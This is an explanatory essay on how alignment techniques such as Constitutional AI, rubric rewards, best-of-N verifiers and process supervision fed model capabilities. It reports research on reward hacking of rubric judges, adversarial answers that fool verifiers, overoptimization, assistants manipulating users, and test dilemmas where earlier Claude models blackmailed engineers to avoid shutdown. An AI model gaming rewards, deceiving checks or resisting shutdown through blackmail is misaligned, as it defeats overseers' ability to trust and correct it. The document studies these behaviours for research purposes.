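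DeepSeek credits this feedback with "notable alignment effects", meaning much better performance in subjective evaluations, though it gives no separate figure for the gain. It presents the approach as a way for language models to improve themselves. A method for training a harmless assistant without human labels for harm had become a general source of rewards for better answers. DeepSeek kept the idea of guiding the judge with written principles, which it calls "constitutional inputs".

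Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, built a similar system for Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters released in July 2025. The model compares pairs of its own answers against written criteria, including clarity, engaging conversation and objectivity. Other criteria, such as a ban on opening with praise for the user, are meant to prevent reward hacking. Moonshot also trains the model as a judge on tasks with checkable answers, hoping to improve its verdicts on subjective ones. The company warned that its criteria may favor answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous. OpenAI has reportedly pursued a "universal verifier" with a similarly broad purpose.

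### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric reward is a score that a model computes by marking an answer against written criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used such rewards in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) to extend reinforcement learning from mathematics and coding to questions without a simple answer key. They had a language model use reference answers to write a rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria.

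For each criterion $j$, a judge model decides whether the answer meets it ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$). If $w_j$ is the weight of the criterion, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give over the first four hours to a patient with severely acidic blood. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. The table shows how two invented answers score on five of the criteria, in shortened form, with the weights used in training. Answer A calculates the full dose and recommends giving all of it, while Answer B recommends the smaller dose but leaves out the calculation.

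| Criterion | Category | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | Essential | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | Essential | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Notes that the patient's acidosis is severe | Optional | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
| Warns about overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | Not met | Met |

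The weights add up to 3.9. Answer A earns 1.3, for a reward of 0.33, and answer B earns 2.6, for a reward of 0.67. During training, the model writes 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Answer A would usually score below that average, but it still gets a third of the marks even though it makes a dangerous recommendation. If every other answer in the group were worse, training would reinforce it.

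Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark from 1 to 10. Compared with a judge that gave marks without a rubric, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's scores, in relative terms, by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

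A smaller experiment shows where the benefit came from. The researchers trained models on part of HealthBench and tested them on 1,000 held-out prompts.

| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark, without rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
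| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric helped about as much as a reference answer, and using both helped more. So the method does not depend entirely on expert knowledge, though it works better with it. The weights seem to matter less, since removing the importance labels in another comparison raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

It is unclear how much alignment research influenced rubric rewards. They resemble Constitutional AI, with a checklist for each question instead of 16 general principles, but Gunjal and colleagues do not cite the Constitutional AI paper. Gunjal and colleagues build on medical benchmarks with detailed criteria and on reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and they show that an automatic check is a special case of their formula, with one criterion and a weight of 1. Teachers have used rubrics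 for much longer, and *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) points to decades of education research on them. DeepSeek-V3 explicitly draws on Constitutional AI, but rubric rewards might well have appeared without it.

### Gaming the checklist

Training against a fixed rubric gives a model time to learn to exploit the rubric's weaknesses. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short stories this way. Its reward rose almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the original model did not improve consistently. When they trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence, overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined, while performance on the chosen criterion kept rising.

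Part of the problem is that judges make mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash as a judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It judged factual accuracy correctly 87% of the time but caught only 14% of the answers that were too long. A model trained against such a judge could pad its answers with little penalty. Real judges have many biases at once, which makes the effects of each hard to separate. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore planted known biases in a judge and studied when models began to exploit them (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

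Even an accurate judge cannot correct for what a rubric leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on medical questions, using three leading models as judges. When given the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Because the judges were AI models, the result does not establish what doctors would prefer, but it does show that training can improve an answer by one standard while making it worse by another.

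Researchers have tried several ways to reduce reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes dropping a random subset of the rubric's criteria at each training step so that the model never has a fixed target. It measures hacking by comparing the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family. Motwani and colleagues tried a similar approach, and the win rate rose from 57.5% to 65.7% on one fiction benchmark but fell from 61.1% to 55.4% on another. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubrics before training.

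*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei, 2026) used fixed programs to check every criterion that allowed it and left the rest to a judge model. An answer that clearly fails an essential criterion gets no reward. In the bicarbonate example, answer A would rightly lose its third of the marks, but answer B would also get nothing because it leaves out the formula. On 15 benchmarks that combine images and text, the method beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data.

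Motwani and colleagues addressed reward hacking differently. A frozen copy of the original model compared stories in pairs, at first on one criterion, and the researchers added another every 100 steps. The newest criterion always carried half the weight. The model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps without a stronger teacher or human preference data, and three professional annotators preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The method relies on the generation-verification gap, the degree to which checking an answer is easier than producing it. Even a small model can often recognize a better story than it usually writes. The remedy for reward hacking also made the model more capable, which supports the entanglement explanation.

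Models can also write their own rubrics. *Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had a model list criteria before answering and rewarded it partly for meeting them. The model could cheat by writing a few trivial criteria, so it got an extra reward that was highest for a list of ten. It could still list ten trivial criteria, but it also had to satisfy a reference rubric. It averaged 3.87 points more on three instruction-following tests than a model trained with ordinary rubric rewards.

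DeepSeek has meanwhile become more reliant on model judgments. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes abandoning reward models that output a single number, which need large amounts of human labeling. On tasks that are hard to verify, the model being trained now grades answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its grading and answering together. DeepSeek says this makes scoring robust and improves performance with few human annotations, but it gives no figures for either effect.

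This arrangement makes the judge somewhat less independent of the model it evaluates. Bai and colleagues used a feedback model that reinforcement learning did not change, and Motwani and colleagues froze their judge. In DeepSeek-V4, a change that makes the model's answers worse could also make it worse at noticing their flaws. Bai and colleagues wrote that AI supervision could work for very capable systems only if the supervisor's ability kept pace and the supervisor stayed aligned with its developers' goals. Joint training may help the judge's ability keep pace, but it does not ensure that the judge stays aligned.

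### What remained an alignment method

Rubric rewards preserve two of Constitutional AI's original aims, because anyone can read the criteria and developers can change them without collecting new preference labels. They help less with another aim, supervising AI on work that people cannot judge. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results from rubrics based on reference answers, which are available only when a person or a stronger model can already produce a good answer.

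Anthropic still uses a constitution to shape its models' conduct. The current version describes how Claude should act and why, and the company also trains on the text itself. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional ethical dilemmas in which earlier models had sometimes acted badly, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. In experiments on older Claude models, training on documents about the constitution reduced misbehavior, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. The researchers also trained a model to advise people who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight. This cut the model's own misbehavior in the test dilemmas to about zero, even though the person, not the AI, faced the dilemma in the training examples.

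Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence by itself. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a companion post, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test, while Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Anthropic also found that other behaviors kept improving on its automated alignment assessment, which is more informative because it covers more than the blackmail scenario.

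Incentives explain this work less well than they explain rubric rewards. Customers rarely use an assistant in situations where it could blackmail someone, so training it not to does little for everyday performance, though Anthropic still has an incentive to protect its reputation.

It is also uncertain how far such training generalizes. The advice experiment worked better than direct training on similar cases, but it shows transfer from one kind of ethical dilemma to another, which is a smaller step than transfer to work that people cannot check.

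## Trained verifiers and best-of-N selection

Judge models can also improve answers after training. In best-of-N selection, one model writes N answers to a question, a second model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. The second model may be a reward model or a verifier, which judges whether an answer is correct. The model that writes the answers needs no further training, but each question takes more test-time compute, which is the computation used while answering.

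The origins of best-of-N are more mixed than those of RLHF or Constitutional AI. Stiennon and colleagues, who were motivated by safety, analyzed it in an appendix to their 2020 paper on summarization. Other researchers used the same idea around the same time to write better stories and solve math problems, and OpenAI's best-known paper on verifiers was also about performance.

### Stories, word problems and web search

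In *Collaborative Storytelling with Large-scale Neural Language Models*, Nichols, Gao and Gomez (2020) built a program that takes turns with a person to write a story. One copy of GPT-2 wrote candidate sentences and a second copy chose among them. To train the second copy, the researchers collected 2,200 stories in which people had repeatedly picked the best of ten continuations. They preferred ranking to using a larger language model because it let them adjust how much computation to spend on each sentence.

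*Generate & Rank* (Shen, Yin and colleagues, 2021), from Peking University and Huawei, applied a similar method to mathematics. One small slip makes a whole equation wrong, and a model that only imitates correct equations gets no practice in spotting slips. The researchers therefore trained a ranker on the model's own mistakes and on correct equations they had deliberately altered. The system scored 85.4% on Math23K, a set of Chinese word problems, up from a previous best of 78.4%. Part of that gain came from a stronger language model, which scored 80.8% without the ranker.

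A month later, OpenAI's *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) proposed verifiers "to increase performance" and gave no safety motive. The team wanted a method that would improve faster than ordinary fine-tuning as data increased, and they acknowledged that both earlier systems were similar to theirs.

Six of the same researchers also worked on *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions with quoted sources. The team's aims were closer to alignment. They wanted language models to make fewer false statements, and they required references because people can check whether a source supports a claim much more easily than they can check it from scratch. They thanked Christiano and another alignment researcher, Beth Barnes, for suggesting the project.

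Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that training rewarded the model for choosing references that labelers would find convincing, even if those references gave a one-sided picture. They suggested debate as a possible remedy, with models trained to find evidence both for and against a claim.

Nakano and colleagues trained WebGPT's reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons, following the recipe of Stiennon and colleagues, and compared two ways of using it. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the model trained only by imitation 68% of the time. They preferred answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model only 58% of the time over the same baseline, and adding reinforcement learning to best-of-64 gave little further benefit. People also preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. On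 TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, 75% of the best-of-64 answers were true, but only 54% were both true and informative. WebGPT did better than GPT-3 on this test but worse than people.

A project on truthfulness had thus shown that best-of-N could beat reinforcement learning at producing answers people liked. But the comparison was not quite even, because best-of-64 used far more computation per question. The reward model had also been trained mostly on answers produced by imitation and selection, which may have made it less reliable at scoring answers produced by reinforcement learning.

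### Training a verifier on sampled answers

Cobbe and colleagues needed problems that were easy to mark but still hard for language models. They commissioned GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that take between two and eight steps of arithmetic, and kept 1,000 for testing. One problem asks how many cookies each of 16 people gets if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen. (The answer is six.)

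"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" first trained a GPT-3 model to imitate written solutions, stopping after two passes through the data because further training made the model's attempts less varied. This model then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, about 750,000 in total. Each solution was labeled correct if its final number matched the known answer. A second model, the verifier, learned from these labels to predict whether a solution to a given problem was correct. No person had to read the solutions, but some labels were wrong because flawed reasoning sometimes leads to the right number.

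For each test problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer, so the verifier improved performance about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. But if computation per token is proportional to the number of parameters, writing 100 solutions with the small model and scoring them with an equally small verifier takes about seven times as much computation as writing one solution with the large model. The verifier did not help when there were few training problems, probably because it memorized their answers.

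Accuracy rose with the number of sampled solutions up to about 400 per problem, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the decline to "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier", which a wider search is more likely to find. They found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. This suggested to them that verifiers often relied on rough cues rather than checking solutions thoroughly.

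### Why the verifier limits the gain

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the verifier. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time and its attempts are independent. The probability that ten attempts include at least one correct answer is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

But the user still has to find it. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it will on average accept 18 of the 20 correct ones and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is correct with probability

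$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.69$$

The table shows what happens if the system picks at random among the accepted answers, or among all the answers if the verifier accepts none. The last column is for a better verifier, which accepts only 1% of wrong answers.

| Answers sampled | At least one is correct | Chosen answer is correct (verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers) | Chosen answer is correct (verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers) |
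|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% | 84% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 69% | 96% |

With the weaker verifier, going from 10 samples to 100 gains only three percentage points, while switching to the better verifier at 10 samples gains 18. Harder questions make the problem worse. If the model is right only 1% of the time, 100 attempts will include at least one correct answer 63% of the time, but only about 8% of the answers the weaker verifier accepts will be correct.

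Best-of-N selects the highest-scoring answer, so results can be worse than the table suggests. Every extra sample is another chance for a wrong answer to outscore all the correct ones. If some wrong answers get very high scores, accuracy can fall as N grows, as it did on GSM8K.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between how often a model produces a correct answer and how often standard methods select one. A small Llama 3 model attempted competition mathematics problems from the MATH test. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one was correct on 82.9% of problems, and with 10,000 attempts, on 98.4%. Over the same range, the share of problems on which the best selection method chose a correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The methods tested were reward models and majority vote, in which the most common final answer wins.

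### Overoptimization of reward models

The decline on GSM8K after 400 samples is an example of overoptimization, a form of reward hacking in which real performance falls as the score rises. Measuring it properly would take an enormous number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers with a small model and scored them with the gold model.

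The small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}}$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the same measure of change that RLHF's penalty uses. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the initial gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly it wears off. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, it peaks at $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 samples, and by 60,000 samples the gain has fallen by only 7%. The decline is slow because $d$ grows slowly with N. The researchers chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

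Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score that selection could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues also found that the KL penalty in reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

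Their stated motive was alignment. They wrote that understanding the effect "could be critical for avoiding dangerous misalignment of future AI systems". But a company that only wants better answers also needs to know how many samples to take and when to stop training. This is some of the better evidence for the entanglement explanation, because developers can use a study of how a safety method fails to get more performance out of it.

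The experiment leaves out some of what worries alignment researchers most. The gold model replaces human judgment, so the results can't show what happens when people approve of bad answers, as they did with the robot hand that seemed to grasp an object. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might not hold for systems that could.

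Later research has looked for ways to push the peak higher. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combines several reward models, since larger ones are not always practical. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much the amount of preference data limits the gain. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence from the original model, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

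$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\, K)}$$

For best-of-N, the KL divergence $K$ is close to $\ln N - 1$. Extra samples therefore help only up to a limit set by the comparison data, and only more comparisons can raise that limit, very slowly. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested best-of-N with up to 8,192 samples, using a gold model in place of people. That 500-fold increase in the number of comparisons, $M$, raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%. Their formula fitted the results well, but for the smallest reward model it was hardly better than a plain logarithm.

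### Test-time compute becomes a way to scale

By 2024, researchers were treating the number of samples as something to scale up, like the size of a model or its training data. Brown and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, and counted a bug as fixed if any attempt passed the benchmark's tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% at a total cost of about $11, while single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. A programmer would need equally good tests to get the same benefit on a new bug.

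Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, studied how best to use a fixed amount of computation on a mathematics problem. They found that having the model revise its first answer several times often helped on easier problems, while on harder ones it could be better to sample many separate attempts or search with a verifier that scored each step. Choosing the strategy by difficulty matched the performance of best-of-N with about a quarter of the computation. On problems that a small model sometimes solved, extra test-time compute could let it beat a model 14 times its size. On the hardest problems, the extra compute helped very little, and more pretraining worked better.

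These savings are somewhat overstated, because Snell and colleagues estimated each problem's difficulty from 2,048 sampled answers and did not count the compute this took. They also saw overoptimization when a verifier trained on human-labeled GPT-4 solutions did badly with their own model, and even simple best-of-N selection picked answers that the verifier had mistakenly scored highly.

Later comparisons agree that no single strategy is always best. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) finds that the best choice depends on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. With a well-chosen strategy, a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on 500 MATH problems. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested eight models and found that the best achievable performance kept rising with the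 computation budget, but only if the strategy suited the model and the problem.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, brought test-time compute into a leading product. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on AIME, a difficult competition for high school students.

| How o1 chose its answer | AIME problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 74% |
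| Majority vote of 64 attempts | 83% |
| Highest score from a learned scoring function, 1,000 attempts | 93% |

The last row uses best-of-N selection, three years after Cobbe and colleagues used it. But most of the improvement over GPT-4o came without any selection, because reinforcement learning had trained o1 to write a long chain of thought. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that o1 learned to try and reject approaches within its own reasoning, without a separate search program. It is also unclear how much of the gain from 83% to 93% came from the scoring function, since the 93% result used about 16 times as many attempts as the vote.

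The 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics gave a clearer test of selection. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with further training, and contestants could submit 50 programs per problem. The model wrote many more than 50 and chose among them using the public tests, tests it had written itself and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for a random choice. When OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, with no selection beforehand, because the competition's grader in effect acted as a perfect verifier.

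Commercial products have since adopted parallel sampling. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes gpt-5-thinking-pro, the successor to o3 Pro, as the company's reasoning model with "parallel test time compute". It does not explain how the system chooses or combines the parallel attempts, so it is unclear whether the product uses a learned verifier. OpenAI did not repeat its safety evaluations in this setting because it considered the results for the ordinary reasoning model a good guide.

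Verifiers have also improved. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier that reasons through a solution, forwards from the problem and backwards from the answer, and can run Python code to check calculations. Accuracy on MATH problems rose from 73.8% with 32 samples to 79.0% with 128. The best 70-billion-parameter reward model in the comparison, which gave only a score, reached 55.4% with 128 samples. Much of this advantage came from reasoning itself, since an ordinary 4-billion-parameter reasoning model reached 72.4% as a judge without the special training. With the weakest scorer tested, more samples still reduced accuracy on GSM8K, from 66.0% with 32 samples to 57.5% with 128.

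### Learned verifiers and automatic answer checks

These results relied on learned verifiers, automatic checks, or both. A learned verifier estimates whether an answer is right and can be wrong. An automatic check compares an answer with a known solution or runs a program against tests. WebGPT's reward model and o1's scoring function on AIME are learned verifiers, while Brown and colleagues' result on software bugs depended entirely on automatic tests. OpenAI's programming entry used both methods.

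Automatic checks now have a larger role in training than in selection, because laboratories use them as rewards, as DeepSeek did for R1. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), credits this approach with substantial gains in mathematics and coding. DeepSeek's algorithm, like the one in the rubric experiments, favors answers that score above their group's average. If answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 for being correct and 0 otherwise, its weight in training, negative for answers below the average, is

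$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets 3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect on training. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every answer matches the average and the problem has no effect. A model that solves a problem once in 16 attempts can therefore learn to solve it more often, whereas best-of-N has to find a correct answer again for every new question.

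This technique owes little to alignment research. Checking a number against an answer key or running a program's tests requires no theory of human preferences. The policy-gradient algorithms are also general tools, though OpenAI's RLHF projects had shown that they could work on large language models. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning in its o1 announcement but did not say what supplied the reward. *o1 tutorial*, slides on how the model might work, assumes an automatic check during training but also notes that OpenAI was mainly interested in learned verifiers.

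The two lines are also closely connected, because answer keys can be used to train verifiers. Cobbe and colleagues used known answers to label their verifier's training solutions in 2021, and Zhang and colleagues rewarded their verifier in 2026 for verdicts that matched the known answers. Such a verifier can then judge new problems that have no answer key, though Yang and colleagues warn that it can still be reward-hacked.

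Learned verifiers are a weaker example than RLHF of a safety method that became a capability method. Shen and colleagues had the essential idea for mathematics before OpenAI published its version, and they were only trying to improve scores, so laboratories would very probably have adopted verifiers without any alignment research. Alignment researchers contributed more to the use of reward models trained on human preferences and to the measurement of overoptimization than to verifiers.

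WebGPT's safety aim was to help people judge claims that they could not easily check. Verifiers trained on answer keys do little to further that aim, because someone must already know the answers to the training problems. The labels also mark a solution as correct when it reaches the right number through bad reasoning, so the verifier learns to score such solutions highly.

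## Process supervision and the checking of reasoning steps

Process supervision gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer. A verifier trained with process supervision can learn to reject a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning. Beyond improving mathematics scores, alignment researchers hoped to use the method to reward AI systems for reasoning that people endorse, rather than for results reached by any means.

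### The safety argument

*The spectrum* (2022), from the small research organization Ought, compares this with the way people trust engineering. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had seen many similar telescopes succeed. Ought wanted AI systems to earn trust the same way, by splitting long tasks into short steps that people could demonstrate or check. For example, a system asked whether iron supplements are worth taking might search for studies, keep those with a relevant population and a low risk of bias, and summarize them.

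Ought gave two reasons for preferring process supervision. The first was safety, because a sufficiently capable system may be able to raise a measure of results more easily by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the job. The second was capability, because results are difficult or impossible to collect for tasks such as forecasting over decades or planning policy, but people can judge the steps immediately. The original case for process supervision was therefore partly about making AI more useful, though for tasks that Ought thought would help people manage AI well.

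Ought was not confident that process supervision would outcompete training on results. Training a whole system on a single measure of results nearly always improves that measure, and vision and language researchers had already replaced carefully structured systems with ones trained end to end.

DeepMind's *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) extends the safety argument with the example of an assistant trained to maximize its users' overall satisfaction. The assistant might learn to nudge users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action by itself, a later change in their preferences does not affect the reward for the action that caused it, so training does not favor manipulation. The drawback is that people must understand the actions they rate. Anyone can score a computer chip's layout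 by its size and power consumption, but judging each design decision takes an expert.

### The first comparison

The experiment tested a much narrower claim, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K word problems. In the version most focused on results, Uesato and colleagues trained the model on those of its own solutions that reached the right number, whatever the reasoning. In the version most focused on process, it learned to imitate solutions written by people. The researchers also trained a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, on 1,560 solutions that people had checked for the first major mistake.

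The researchers counted wrong final answers, then asked people to check the reasoning in 200 solutions per model that had reached the right answer.

| What the model learned from | How it chose among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
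| Right final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training produced similar final accuracy, but models trained on results reached right answers through bad reasoning far more often. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained on results correctly answered 12, but its reasoning included the statement that "there are 2 days in a day". Training on results did have the advantage of needing only the final number for each question, not a full written solution.

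The outcome reward model was trained only on whether solutions ended in the right answer, but surprisingly, its scores for individual steps agreed with people's judgments of those steps 85% of the time, and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. When they used this reward model to train a language model, the rate of flawed reasoning fell to 5.5%, compared with 12.4% for training directly on final answers. In arithmetic, feedback on results can therefore approximate feedback on process. They expected this to work less well elsewhere, because a wrong step usually spoils a calculation, whereas manipulating a user may well improve the user's rating.

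Researchers outside alignment had already built a step-level verifier to make language models better at reasoning. Uesato and colleagues compared their own process reward model with it. The verifier labeled steps by matching their intermediate results, without human judgment, and gave slightly worse final accuracy.

### *Let's Verify Step by Step*

OpenAI then tried process supervision on harder problems with much more feedback. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used problems from the MATH dataset and started from a GPT-4 model that had not been trained with RLHF. The team included Jan Leike and several researchers who had built OpenAI's GSM8K verifier.

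Labelers read solutions written by the model and marked each step positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step might be technically valid but unhelpful. The labelers knew the correct final answer but did not see a reference solution, and in nearly all the data they stopped at the first negative step. These labels show where the mistake is in a wrong solution, while an outcome label shows only that there is one. The final dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

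The process reward model learned to predict the probability $p_i$ that each step is correct. A solution with $n$ steps gets the score

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

which estimates the probability that every step is correct. Five steps at 0.95 each give $0.95^5$, or about 0.77. Four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.4 give about 0.38, so a single doubtful step halves the score even though the other four look better than any step in the first solution. An average would hardly separate the two, at 0.95 and 0.87. Multiplying does penalize length, however. Twenty steps at 0.95 score only 0.36, slightly less than the five-step solution with the doubtful step.

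Human labels were expensive, so Lightman and colleagues selected the solutions that would teach the reward model the most. These were "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current reward model rated highly but which reached a wrong final answer. The reward model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of them. This is a form of active learning, in which a model's errors determine which examples people label next. The researchers estimated that it made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a randomly chosen solution. The estimate comes from experiments with smaller models, in which the large process reward model supplied the labels instead of people.

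To compare reward models, the researchers had GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and used best-of-N selection to pick one solution per problem. They also tested on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question.

| Selection method | MATH problems solved | Exam questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% | 72.9% |
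| Outcome reward model | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |

The process reward model's lead grew as the number of solutions increased. Because extra samples bring more convincing wrong answers, the growing lead suggests that this model was less likely to score them highly. The exam results could not reflect memorized answers, because OpenAI chose exams released after it compiled GPT-4's pretraining data.

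The large reward models were trained on different data, which makes the 5.8-point gap on MATH hard to interpret. The outcome reward model learned from over ten times as many solutions, but the process reward model's solutions were chosen to be difficult. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions and changed only the type of label. The large process reward model supplied the step labels. Process supervision did better at every amount of data. A small amount of it performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, which the researchers thought explained why Uesato and colleagues had seen little difference in final accuracy.

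They attribute the advantage to credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error, so learning that another attempt failed adds little information, much less than learning that the first six steps were right and the seventh was wrong.

### Whether the alignment tax was negative

Lightman and colleagues wrote that process supervision "incurs a negative alignment tax", because they considered it safer and it performed better. They hoped this would encourage other developers to adopt it. OpenAI added the qualification "at least in the math domain" in its announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023).

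The experiment supports only the part of this claim about performance. It measured how often the selected solution had the right final answer, not how often its reasoning was sound, and it did not test for deception, manipulation or tampering. The case that process supervision is safer rests on the earlier arguments from Ought and DeepMind. Uesato and colleagues had measured the reasoning, but their results give little support for process supervision in this comparison. When the two kinds of reward model chose among solutions from the same language model, the rates of flawed reasoning were 3.5% and 4.4%, a difference well within the disagreement between human raters.

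Lightman and colleagues also did not use their reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions. They fine-tuned that model beforehand on mathematical text and on correct solutions in a step-by-step format, then kept it fixed and used the reward models to choose among its answers. The safety argument is about what a model learns when developers reward its reasoning, so the experiment could not test it. OpenAI nevertheless opened its announcement by describing a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which makes the result sound closer to the safety proposal than it was.

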